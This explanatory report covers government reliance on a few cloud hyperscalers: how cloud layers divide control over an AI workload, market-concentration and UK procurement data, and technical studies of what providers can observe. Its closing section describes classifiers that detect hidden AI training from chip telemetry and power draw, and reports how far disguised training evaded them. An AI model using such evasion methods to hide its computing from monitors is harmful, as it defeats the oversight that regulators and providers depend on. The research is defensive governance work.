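# Government Dependence on a Few Cloud Providers and the Monitoring and Control of AI Workloads

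## How cloud computing divides control over an AI workload

Cloud computing is the renting of computers, storage and software over a network. The usual definition, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that a customer can take up and release with little effort (Mell and Grance, 2011, *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*). Three American companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rent out most of it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened in 2006, Google's cloud in 2008 and Microsoft Azure in 2010 (Ramzanali, 2025, *How to Regulate the Cloud*). The industry calls these companies hyperscalers because they run very large data centres all over the world.

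Many governments now run much of their computing, and a growing share of their AI, on machines owned by a few cloud providers. A ministry can decide alone who may look at a job and who may stop it if it owns the computers, but if it rents them, it shares those decisions with the provider and often with the company that made the AI model. How they share these decisions depends on what the ministry rents.

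A hypothetical ministry uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to summarise benefit claims. The model turns each claimant's file, including letters and medical notes, into a one-page summary for the caseworker. Governments do process claims in the cloud, at least without the AI. According to the vendor, AWS (2026), the US housing department moved its paper-based mortgage-insurance claims to a government cloud in nine days during the pandemic and processed 144,000 of them there in the first year.

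### From owning to renting

In December 2010 the US government's chief information officer, Vivek Kundra, published a 25-point plan for federal computing that included a "Cloud First" policy. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), the policy required agencies to use a cloud whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. The White House's *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy* of February 2011 estimated that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in yearly IT spending could move to the cloud. In a speech quoted in the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Blog Profile*, Kundra described the change as one "from asset ownership to service provisioning". Britain adopted its own policy in 2013. According to the announcement, *Government adopts 'Cloud First' policy for public sector IT*, public bodies at first only had to evaluate cloud options before any others.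 Tech Monitor later reported stricter wording. The current *Government Cloud First policy* requires central departments to default to public cloud, meaning a cloud open to any customer, and to be able to justify any other choice.

The providers meanwhile built separate clouds for governments. In August 2011, AWS opened its first, GovCloud, an isolated set of data centres on US soil that only US citizens operate. The CIA signed a $600 million contract with AWS in 2013 on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies, and the company opened a cloud for Top Secret work in 2014 and one for Secret work in 2017. The Pentagon later included AWS in JWCC, its joint cloud contract with four providers. By 2026 nearly every US federal agency was an AWS customer in some capacity, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). GovCloud customers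 can now choose among more than 20 AI models without leaving it. One reason governments keep renting, according to Duffy's *America’s Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem* (2026), is that the hyperscalers spend more on maintenance and security than many states could.

### What the ministry rents

The lowest layer of a cloud service is a building with power, cooling and guards. It houses racks of servers, some of them fitted with AI accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of AI models. The provider runs a host operating system and a virtualisation layer on each server. The virtualisation layer is software that splits one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The customer who rents a virtual machine installs a "guest" operating system and whatever programs it likes.

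The provider also runs the control plane, its software for creating, sizing, billing, suspending and deleting what customers rent. When a ministry official orders four more machines or deletes them, the command goes to the control plane. At a higher layer, the provider may offer a managed model service, in which it runs the AI model and the customer only sends and receives text. The top layer is the application, here the screen on which a caseworker clicks "summarise".

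Cloud services are classified by how far up this stack the provider's control extends. Simmon (2018) explains in *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145* that under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, but nothing underneath. Under platform as a service, the customer controls only its applications and perhaps some settings. Under software as a service, it controls little beyond a few user settings. A managed model service is closer to software as a service, although the ministry still writes its own application around it.

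| Layer | Rented servers | Managed model service | Air-gapped cloud on the ministry's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, guards | Provider | Provider | Ministry |
| Chips, host machines, virtualisation | Provider | Provider | Infrastructure operator |
| Control plane | Provider | Provider | Infrastructure operator |
| AI model | Ministry runs its own copy | Provider runs it, partly on the developer's terms | Ministry or operator runs a local copy |
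| Claims application | Ministry | Ministry | Ministry |

The "infrastructure operator" in the last column may be the provider, a contractor or the ministry itself, and a good deal turns on which.

NIST's definition of cloud computing includes metering. The system measures storage, processing and network traffic so that the provider and customer can monitor use and the provider can bill for it. A provider therefore cannot run a cloud without observing something about its customers' workloads. What it can infer from this metadata is a separate technical question.

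### Training a model and running one

An AI workload is a computing job that either trains a model or runs one. In training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. Frontier developers do this on thousands of chips in one place. When a model is run, which is called inference, its parameters stay fixed and each new input passes through them. Our ministry runs a model but does not train one.

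The computation used in training and running a model is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers, so a FLOP count measures total work, not speed. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training takes about 6. If the ministry's model has 70 billion parameters and each claim, with its summary, comes to 5,000 tokens, one claim takes about 7 × 10^14 FLOP and a year's million claims take about 7 × 10^20. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would have taken its developer about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, equal to about 9,000 years of claims at that rate.

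Because of that gap, a regulator who looks for dangerous AI projects by counting FLOP will find the developer but not the ministry. The ministry is concerned instead with who can read its claims or stop its summaries during normal operations.

### Four powers and five actors

*Observing* a workload means seeing some information about it, whether only the hours on the bill or the full text of every claim. *Throttling* it means slowing it down or capping its resources while leaving it running. *Auditing* it means checking it against a rule or a promise, with a right to obtain records and answers. *Cutting it off* means ending access by suspending an account, withdrawing a model or stopping the machines.

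Observing a workload, demanding an explanation of it and shutting it off are separate powers, and one party may not hold all three. An engineer at the provider may be able to watch a job's network traffic but have no authority to ask what the job is for. An auditor may have that authority but arrive six months later, with only the records to examine. A billing department can suspend an account without knowing what runs on it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates the suspension of whole accounts as "highly feasible" and already widespread, but found that providers could not yet single out a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider can therefore shut down everything a ministry runs on rented servers more easily than it can stop one faulty summariser.

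A customer can test from outside whether a service is available, as Simmon notes, but only the provider can confirm how it shares its machines among customers. The ministry's auditor therefore has to trust the provider's word, or an outside assessor's, at some point. FedRAMP, the US federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, is one way of organising that trust.

Five actors may hold some of these powers, including the provider, the AI developer, the government customer and a regulator. The first three are directly involved in the work, while a regulator usually enforces rules indirectly, through a firm that others cannot do without. Aviation authorities already have airlines verify passengers' identities, and financial authorities have banks verify their customers'. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to play a similar role for the largest AI projects by keeping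 records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, restricting their access. The government is therefore both a customer and a regulator, and these roles can conflict. A benefits ministry may want nobody to keep a copy of its claims, while a regulator investigating a harmful AI system wants the logs.

A foreign state also exerts control by giving orders to a provider under its jurisdiction. Duffy recounts that in June 2024 the US Treasury compelled the American hyperscalers to end service to all their clients in Russia, and that neither the clients nor their own government had any say.

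### On rented servers

Suppose first that the ministry rents virtual machines and installs an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to download. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company runs everything from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the building. The ministry manages the guest operating system, the firewall settings, its data and the choice of encryption.

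The ministry can therefore hold the keys to its stored claims, but while the model processes a claim, the text is ordinarily unencrypted in the memory of a machine whose host software belongs to the provider. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep memory encrypted too, is meant to close this gap. Without it, the ministry relies partly on the provider's own internal controls to keep the provider from reading claims.

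The ministry's application logs who requested each summary, and the provider's control plane logs which machines ran and for how long. Either party can stop the job, and the provider can also slow it by limiting the machines available to it. The model's developer cannot stop it, because the ministry is running its own copy of the model.

### On a managed model service

If the ministry gives up its own copy of the model and sends each claim to a managed model service such as Amazon Bedrock, it no longer has to maintain the model itself. But the claims then pass in readable form through a system that the provider runs, and the model's developer is involved again.

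In June 2026 AWS began offering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock. Customers had to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic because, according to AWS (2026), Anthropic required 30-day retention and human review. With every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now shares no content with model developers and does any human review itself, according to its documentation page *Data retention*. It still stores all traffic to Fable 5 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what an automated classifier flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

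A ministry can forbid all data retention across its account. Bedrock then refuses its requests to Fable 5 but still accepts requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, without storing anything. Anthropic decides who qualifies for an exemption for Claude models, so it can affect whether another party keeps a copy of the claims even if it never sees them. This power over the workload would be easy to miss on a diagram of who handles the data.

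Microsoft divides control slightly differently on Foundry, its equivalent service. OpenAI and the other model developers have no access to prompts there. Microsoft's systems check for signs of abuse, and its employees may read samples that those systems flag. For deployments in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. Approved customers can have the data storage for abuse monitoring and the human review turned off, and can confirm this by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false". This check is useful but is a weak audit, because the value comes from Microsoft's own control plane. Customers can add encryption with their own key for most stored data, but only on top of Microsoft's encryption, which always stays in place.

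The ministry can shut the system off at any time by no longer sending claims, and the provider can do so by no longer responding to them. Microsoft reserves the right to throttle or suspend customers where it detects abuse. AWS may suspend a customer that breaks its terms or fails to answer questions sent to the account's email address, so a missed email could in principle stop the summaries. These are the general terms, and AWS warns that its services vary by region, so a ministry using a government cloud would have to check the terms that apply to it.

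### In an air-gapped cloud

An air-gapped cloud has no connection to the public internet. Google sells one that sits on the customer's premises. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes downloading the software elsewhere, carrying it over on a portable drive and checking that the files have not been altered. The control plane is local, and the system never needs to contact Google.

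Google divides the work among three groups. The infrastructure operator installs, patches and monitors the system. The customer's platform administrators set quotas and decide who gets access, so the ministry holds the everyday power to throttle the workload. The application operators build and run the claims software. According to Google Cloud's *Security*, the infrastructure operator has no access to customer data unless a platform administrator grants it in an emergency. If the access system itself has broken down, several people must approve the operator's entry instead.

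The encryption keys are divided the same way. The ministry manages the keys for its storage volumes, and the operator manages separate keys for the underlying drives, so an operator who unlocks a drive should still find the claims encrypted. The system logs every administrative access, and the operator's security team watches the infrastructure logs.

The infrastructure operator can shut the system down. If the ministry is the operator, Google cannot stop the summaries remotely, and neither can a foreign state that gives Google an order. But Google builds every release and could withhold future ones, either by choice or under such an order. The system would presumably keep working, but its security holes would go unpatched. Similarly, the developer can withhold its next model but cannot recall the one already on the ministry's servers.

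Sometimes the provider, rather than the ministry, operates an air-gapped cloud. AWS runs its Top Secret clouds for the US government, and *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announces that Bedrock is now available inside them, starting with an Anthropic model. The air gap blocks access from the internet, but the people who run the machines still work for the provider.

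## Market and procurement data on how concentrated government computing is

A cloud provider's ability to read or stop a ministry's workload matters more when the ministry has few other providers to turn to. Researchers study how concentrated government computing is by adding up cloud companies' sales, tracing payments from public bodies, and looking up who owns the internet addresses that governments use. These methods were not designed to measure government AI, so it helps to check what each figure counts.

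### The world market

The usual source for cloud market shares is Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm. It tracks more than 120 providers and counts their revenue from infrastructure as a service, platform as a service and private clouds that they host or manage for customers (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Infrastructure Services*). *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the firm's latest results, which show that customers spent $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, and that 61% of the total went to AWS, Microsoft and Google.

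Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared) and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones.

| Provider | Share of world spending, Q3 2026 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
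| Oracle | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2% each | 12 |
| Twelve firms, including IBM, OpenAI and Huawei | about 1% each | 12 |
| **Total** | **about 90%** | **about 1,358** |

The missing 10% belongs to firms so small that their squared shares would add at most 10 points to the index. Synergy rounds shares to whole percentages, so the total could be off by up to about 90 points in either direction. A market of seven or eight equal firms would have a similar index of roughly 1,350. US antitrust agencies consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that, so the world cloud market is moderately concentrated.

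The market has also become slightly less concentrated. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three largest firms at 29%, 20% and 13% a year earlier. The squares of those shares added up to 1,410, compared with 1,293 now. Most of the fall comes from Google gaining on AWS, because the three firms' combined share hardly changed.

No ministry chooses from every provider in the world market. A British or American benefits office, for example, is unlikely to put its claims on Alibaba's or Huawei's cloud. Removing the seven Chinese firms from the list and rescaling the remaining shares raises the index to about 1,650. Also removing firms that have no government cloud, or that sell only a database or a model, would raise it further. The index depends heavily on which firms count as realistic alternatives, and there are few for sensitive government work.

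### The claim that 95% of British public bodies depend on the big three

Britain has the most detailed public data on government use of the cloud. About 60% of the public sector's IT systems run on cloud services, counting all providers together, according to *Government's Cloud First policy is 12* (2025), a post on the government's technology blog.

The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026) reported that 95% of the UK public sector depends on American hyperscalers, with billions of pounds concentrated in Microsoft, Amazon and Google systems. The figure comes from Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet?*, which used payment data from Tussell, a public procurement tracker, covering more than 1,100 public bodies in the financial year 2023/24. Computer Weekly found that 95% of them had spent something on hyperscale cloud, or 99% including software that runs on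 it.

Retellings changed the claim slightly by applying the 95% to the big three, whereas Computer Weekly also counted Oracle and IBM as hyperscalers. More importantly, AWS was the only hyperscaler it could identify by name in the payments. Public bodies mostly buy cloud services through resellers, of which Computer Weekly found around 30, including Bytes, Capgemini and Softcat. It recognised them by the accreditations they advertise, such as "AWS Premier Tier Services Partner". Computer Weekly acknowledges that these firms also sell consultancy, so the 95% could include a council that hired one of them for advice alone.

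Estimates of the UK public sector's annual cloud spending differ about tenfold. Tussell's list of the 150 largest technology suppliers accounts for £17.7 billion of public spending in one year, and Computer Weekly attributes £9.9 billion of it to hyperscale cloud, bought directly or through resellers. *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025) cites a government review that put the whole public sector's cloud spending at "more than £1 billion" a year. Computer Weekly's figures for the Ministry of Defence (£1.09 billion) and the tax authority (£1.01 billion) are each about that large. The most likely explanation is that the £9.9 billion includes everything that public bodies paid to firms that resell cloud services, whatever the purchase was.

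*Public Sector Cloud Market Analysis 2026* (Pollard, 2026) reports that new government cloud contracts rose in value from £1.7 billion to £2.6 billion in four years, a 23% rise after inflation. This third figure falls between the other two but does not settle the matter, because the value of a new contract may cover several years of service, while a payment record covers one.

In Computer Weekly's data, 21 of 22 government departments, 270 of 271 NHS organisations and 55 of 64 police bodies spent money on hyperscale cloud. Even if the method wrongly included some of them, very few public bodies avoid the hyperscalers altogether. The data don't measure how heavily each body depends on them, because a council with one small website on AWS counts as much as a department that runs its whole payment system there.

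The resellers also hide the providers' nationality. Tussell's *Tech Titans Report 2025* (2025) found that most of the leading suppliers are British and only a quarter are based in the United States. Counting only the companies named on invoices therefore makes the British state look much less dependent on American companies than it is.

### What internet records show

Computer Weekly's 2026 *Data dive* used public internet records rather than invoices to examine 19 government departments and 10 local councils. The records came from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, where every organisation publishes the information others need to reach it. DNS records name the servers that receive an organisation's email, give the numerical addresses of its websites, and list the outside companies that may send email in its name. The researchers looked up who owned each address, and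 a program sorted the results by supplier and legal jurisdiction.

Of the 2,823 connections found, Microsoft had 466, Google 264 and AWS 137, for a total of 867, or about 31%. The program classed 1,894, about 67%, as internal or local government infrastructure, much of it in data centres that departments use for their own machines.

If the categories do not overlap, the three companies have 93% of the connections outside government, and everyone else has the remaining 62. The Next Web's statement that the three control "the vast majority" of the connections mapped is roughly right for these external connections but wrong for the whole sample. The dependence is therefore heavy where email arrives and where staff or citizens log in.

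DNS records show little about where governments do their computing. Suppose the benefits ministry from the previous section runs its claims summariser on rented servers that only its own staff can reach. Those servers need no public address, so the survey would miss them, however many AI chips they used. The survey could also overstate how much a government relies on a provider. Google's connections were mostly for identity and applications, including domain verification. To verify a domain, an organisation adds a line of text to its DNS records to prove that it owns the name, and the line can stay there long after anyone needs it.

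Computer Weekly also gave each body an "entanglement score", the number of distinct supplier connections divided by the total number of connections. This is close to the reverse of a concentration index, because a department that moved everything to one company would improve its score. The Department for Transport was one of the least entangled bodies, although 79% of its identified footprint was with Google Cloud. Computer Weekly acknowledges that a dispute with that one supplier could paralyse the department.

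The result more relevant to control is that 28 of the 29 bodies use at least one supplier subject to American law. Such suppliers can be ordered to hand over data under the US CLOUD Act. But a supplier that filters a department's email has quite different powers over the department from one that runs its AI model.

### The British competition investigation

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, can require companies to hand over their sales figures. Its *Cloud services market investigation* ran from October 2023 to July 2025.

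The regulator found that AWS and Microsoft each receive "up to 40%" of what British customers spend on cloud services (CMA, *Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). Google is third and much smaller. These upper limits are too vague to calculate an exact concentration index, but two firms with 30% each would contribute 1,800 points, and two with 40% each would contribute 3,200. On any plausible reading, Britain's market is more concentrated than the world's.

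High market shares matter more when customers can't easily move, and the CMA found that they rarely switch providers, The Next Web reported. The CMA blamed egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds, and technical barriers to running one system across several clouds. It also objected to Microsoft charging AWS and Google much more for some of its software than it charges customers of its own cloud, Azure. This gives departments that rely on Windows Server a reason to choose Azure regardless of its quality.

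A low switching rate does not prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay. Customers told the CMA that they valued the two firms' products, but they also described the costs of moving, and the CMA concluded that both companies had significant market power.

The evidence on government purchasing is thinner. CMA's *Appendix K Public sector procurement* reports that most public-sector cloud spending comes from central government and large departments such as health, but the CMA could not precisely measure the public sector's share of the industry's British revenue. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* recounts complaints from smaller providers that public procurement shut them out. Some said that departments did not put contracts out to fair tender and that the largest providers had unfair access to politicians and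 senior officials. These competitors have an interest in the outcome, but losing bidders are also usually the best placed to notice an unfair tender.

In July 2025 the investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on their conduct. When the CMA's board met in March 2026, its chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, recused himself. The board accepted voluntary steps instead of opening the cloud investigations, and promised to work with the government on competition in cloud procurement.

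AWS and Microsoft agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for British customers who leave, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA had seen no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so in May it opened an investigation into the company's business software.

The CMA reviewed progress in October. By then, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and access across different clouds. It plans another update in spring 2027 and may still open a full cloud investigation. It also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in business software, including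 Windows, Office and databases. Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and says its products are open. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for a final decision.

For a ministry, that case may matter more than the cloud commitments. The CMA wants to examine what Microsoft charges rival clouds for its software and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. If officials already write in Word and Microsoft builds Copilot into it, the ministry's office-software contract may determine its AI provider, even if nobody considered AI when signing it.

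### The Pentagon's move from one supplier to four

The US Defense Department once planned to give a single company up to $10 billion of cloud computing work over ten years, under a contract called JEDI (Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure). Officials argued that using one cloud would make it easier to share data across the armed forces. Rival companies objected that the winner would be almost impossible to replace. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019, but Amazon sued, and a judge halted the work in early 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021.

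JWCC, its successor, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. Military buyers assign the work through separate task orders, each placed with one of the four companies, so the list of contract holders does not show how the business is divided. If the four received equal shares of the orders, JWCC would score 2,500 on the concentration index, the lowest score possible with four suppliers. That would still be highly concentrated by the agencies' standard, although much less so than JEDI's 10,000. If one company took 70% of the orders and the others 10% each, the score would be 5,200.

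With a second supplier on the contract, the Pentagon can place its next order with another company. This does not protect a system that already runs on the first supplier's cloud unless someone has built a working copy elsewhere.

Civilian agencies' cloud spending is hard to divide by provider, as in Britain, because federal contract records list the company that the government paid, which is often a reseller such as Carahsoft. To find Microsoft's or Google's share, an analyst has to work out how much the reseller passed on.

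### Who has the AI chips

Cloud sales are a poor guide to who controls AI chips. Sales figures leave out chips that a company uses itself, such as those Google uses to train its models. They also credit revenue to the company that sells the service, which may not own the machines. Anthropic now has 2% of the world cloud market in Synergy's figures, but it rents much of its computing from the hyperscalers listed above it. A ministry that bought Claude directly from Anthropic might think it had avoided the big three, but its claims could still be processed in an Amazon data centre.

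Neoclouds, newer specialist providers that mainly rent out AI accelerators, are a more substantial change. CoreWeave, the largest, went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue within two years and entered the world's top ten at the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Its 2% share in the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to roughly $3.4 billion. SpaceX, which acquired the AI company xAI in 2026, entered the ranking with 3%, and Nebius, another specialist, is close to the top 20.

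These companies matter more for AI than their small shares of the whole cloud market suggest, because that market also includes spending on storage, databases and ordinary servers. They give more choice to a developer that needs thousands of chips, but they help a benefits ministry less, since it also needs security approvals, staff who know the platform and a connection to the systems that hold its claims. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation.

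In 2025 the Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu mapped where the big public clouds offer AI accelerators and found them in just over 30 countries. Most governments therefore cannot rent such chips at home, and must send the work abroad, buy their own machines or do without. A state with a data centre on its soil has some leverage, because it can inspect the building or cut its power, but an American company running the machines is also subject to American law.

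### The missing measurement

Nobody has published the share of government AI workloads that runs on each provider. Market researchers do not separate governments' AI from other customers' computing, and DNS records show only addresses. Procurement records show payments but not the computing jobs they covered, so a department's payment to Capgemini could have been for an AI model, a database or six months of advice.

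Even with perfect records, analysts would have to decide what to count. If a ministry uses an Anthropic model through Amazon Bedrock, they could assign the workload to Amazon, which runs the machines, or to Anthropic, which made the model. Government AI might look spread across many developers even if nearly all of it ran in two companies' data centres. Counting contracts would also give different results from counting FLOP, because one department's large document-processing system can use more computing than a hundred small chatbots.

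The British government's digital service is building a system to collect some of the missing data. The system is meant to provide "a central picture of the total usage" and spending on cloud services across the public sector, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Until it exists, the providers know more about the state's computing than the state does, though each meters only its own government customers.

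## Technical studies of what a provider can see and stop

Cloud providers keep workload metadata for billing and maintenance. These records describe a job without recording its content, using details such as the type of chip, the hours, the network traffic and the power draw. Computer scientists have tested how much an observer can infer from them. Most were considering how a regulator might find large AI training runs, but providers keep the same records on government customers, such as a benefits ministry.

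### What the provider records

Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and interviews with large and small providers to sort these records into layers. The outermost layer identifies the customer by name, payment details, IP address, device and login times. A customer can falsify much of this, though a ministry has little reason to. If a ministry buys through a reseller, however, the account may be in the reseller's name.

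Billing records show which chips the customer rented, how many and for how long. They are the hardest of the provider's data to falsify because the provider assigns the machines. Providers also monitor power use and the traffic between machines, and some collect readings of how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers don't normally inspect the customer's code and data, except on a managed model service, where requests arrive as readable text.

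The table shows what a provider can still see if the ministry encrypts its files with its own keys or uses confidential computing to encrypt data in memory.

| Record | With customer-held keys | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, logins | Visible | Visible |
| Chip type, number, hours | Visible | Visible |
| Which machines exchange data, when and how much | Visible | Visible |
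| Power draw | Visible | Visible |
| How busy chips and memory are | Visible | Partly visible, depending on the hardware |
| Stored claims and model files | Hidden | Hidden only if the customer also encrypts them |
| Claims in memory during processing | Exposed to the provider's host software | Hidden |
| Requests to a managed model service | Readable | Depends on what the protected software does with them |

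### What encryption hides

If the ministry keeps its encryption keys outside the provider's cloud, the provider can't read the stored claims or give anyone else a readable copy. The ministry can also make the files unreadable by withdrawing the keys. This protection is weaker if the keys are stored in the provider's own key service, because the ministry relies on the provider's software to follow its instructions. In either case, the application has to decrypt each claim before an ordinary model can summarise it.

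Confidential computing protects the claim at that moment. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts everything the area writes to memory. Before sending any claims, the ministry asks the processor for a signed report on the software running inside. The signature relies on a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If the report matches the software it expected, the ministry releases its decryption key to the protected area. The ministry then no longer has to trust the provider's staff, only the chip's manufacturer and its own software.

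The same method could let a customer prove something about a job, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues consider this promising, but in 2024 they found that nobody had fully validated it in production.

Neither kind of encryption prevents a provider from switching the machines off, though the provider would know less about what it was stopping. Some metadata can reveal content. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites earlier attacks that recovered a model's design from physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text from a record of which parts of a model had processed it.

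### Counting the computing

A provider can estimate the total computing a customer used with one multiplication:

**compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job actually achieves. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

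10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 10,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about 1.6 times the computing needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the ministry example, and slightly more than the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk.

The provider knows from its billing records which chips a customer used, how many and for how long, so the main uncertainty is utilisation. At 20% the total would be 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 60% it would be 1.6 × 10^25, so a wrong guess could lead the provider to misjudge whether the customer had crossed a threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore distinguish a theoretical estimate, which assumes a utilisation, from an empirical one, which measures it. Counters on the chips give the best measurement. Power draw is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, and the provider has to calibrate the estimate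 for each type of chip.

Even without measuring utilisation, the provider can calculate that this customer used at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the total at 100% utilisation. But that limit applies to the whole account, and the customer may have trained ten small models rather than one large one. A customer could also divide a training run among several providers, each of which would see only its own part. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer with unusually many fast chips stands out even if it leaves the provider early.

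The ministry is a tiny customer by comparison. At 40% utilisation, one of these chips could process a year's claims, one million in total, in about 20 days. In practice the ministry would rent more chips so that caseworkers didn't have to wait, and the chips would be idle much of the time.

All these figures come from the provider's own meters. Outside auditors could check how much computing a provider has allotted to each customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as new, moderately effective and relatively invasive. Chips could also carry their own tamper-resistant meters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes these as still needing research and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus four more years before enough chips had them.

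### Telling training from other work

The formula gives the amount of computing a customer used but not its purpose. Researchers have tried to identify the purpose by training classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples) on the readings that different jobs produce.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released an early public dataset of readings from 3,430 hand-labelled jobs on a cluster at MIT. They tested whether classifiers could identify which of 26 neural-network designs was running from about a minute of data from each chip, including its activity, memory use, temperature and power. One classifier was right 93% of the time when the minute came from the middle of a job. For the opening minute, none of the methods in that comparison did better than about 83%, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data in much the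 same way.

Every labelled job was AI training, so this experiment could not test whether a provider can distinguish AI from other work. In the policy literature, Ansari nevertheless describes a 95% score on the MIT data as accuracy in identifying AI training. The score measured how well a classifier distinguished AI models from one another.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the more relevant test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they read nine counters built into the chips. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings.

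This works because training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text, and correspondingly more energy. Inference only runs the text forwards through the model. Training also passes corrections backwards through the model's parameters, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

The classifier also mistook 3.06% of the non-training samples for training. Because large training runs are rare, this error rate could make most flags wrong. If a provider ran 100,000 jobs, 100 of them training, and the same error rates held for whole jobs, the classifier would catch about 99 training jobs and wrongly flag about 3,060 others. Only about 3% of its flags would be correct. The provider could avoid most of these false alarms by first excluding every customer with too few chips to train a large model, but it would still need people to check the remaining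 flags before it reported or suspended anyone.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. The classifier detected previously unseen disguises 92.2% of the time on average, but only 43–87% of the time for the hardest ones, which they designed with full knowledge of how the classifier worked. It detected at least 99.6% of the disguised jobs that used several chips, and these matter more for governance because training a frontier model takes more than one chip.

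This experiment was simpler than a commercial cloud. The researchers chose and ran every job themselves, on at most eight chips at a time, for about 117 chip-hours in total. A hyperscaler's customers run unfamiliar software and jobs that use thousands of chips. The researchers also assumed that nobody had tampered with the counters. That is reasonable if the provider controls the software that reads them, but less so if a customer rents the whole machine or the provider is under suspicion.

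Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip instead of using the counters. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on models the classifier had not been given before. Disguising the training slowed it by 28–69%. A provider could install such probes in its own building, but an outside inspector would need the provider's permission or a legal right of entry. A follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), uses recordings of one H200 running training hidden inside a declared inference service.

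A meter for a whole building would be easier to install than thousands of probes. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported some that October, but only for simulated data centres. The method looks for a cycle in the building's power use, which rises and falls about once a second during training because thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results. A meter that takes at least two readings a second can pick up this cycle, and a program can follow it as it speeds up or slows down.

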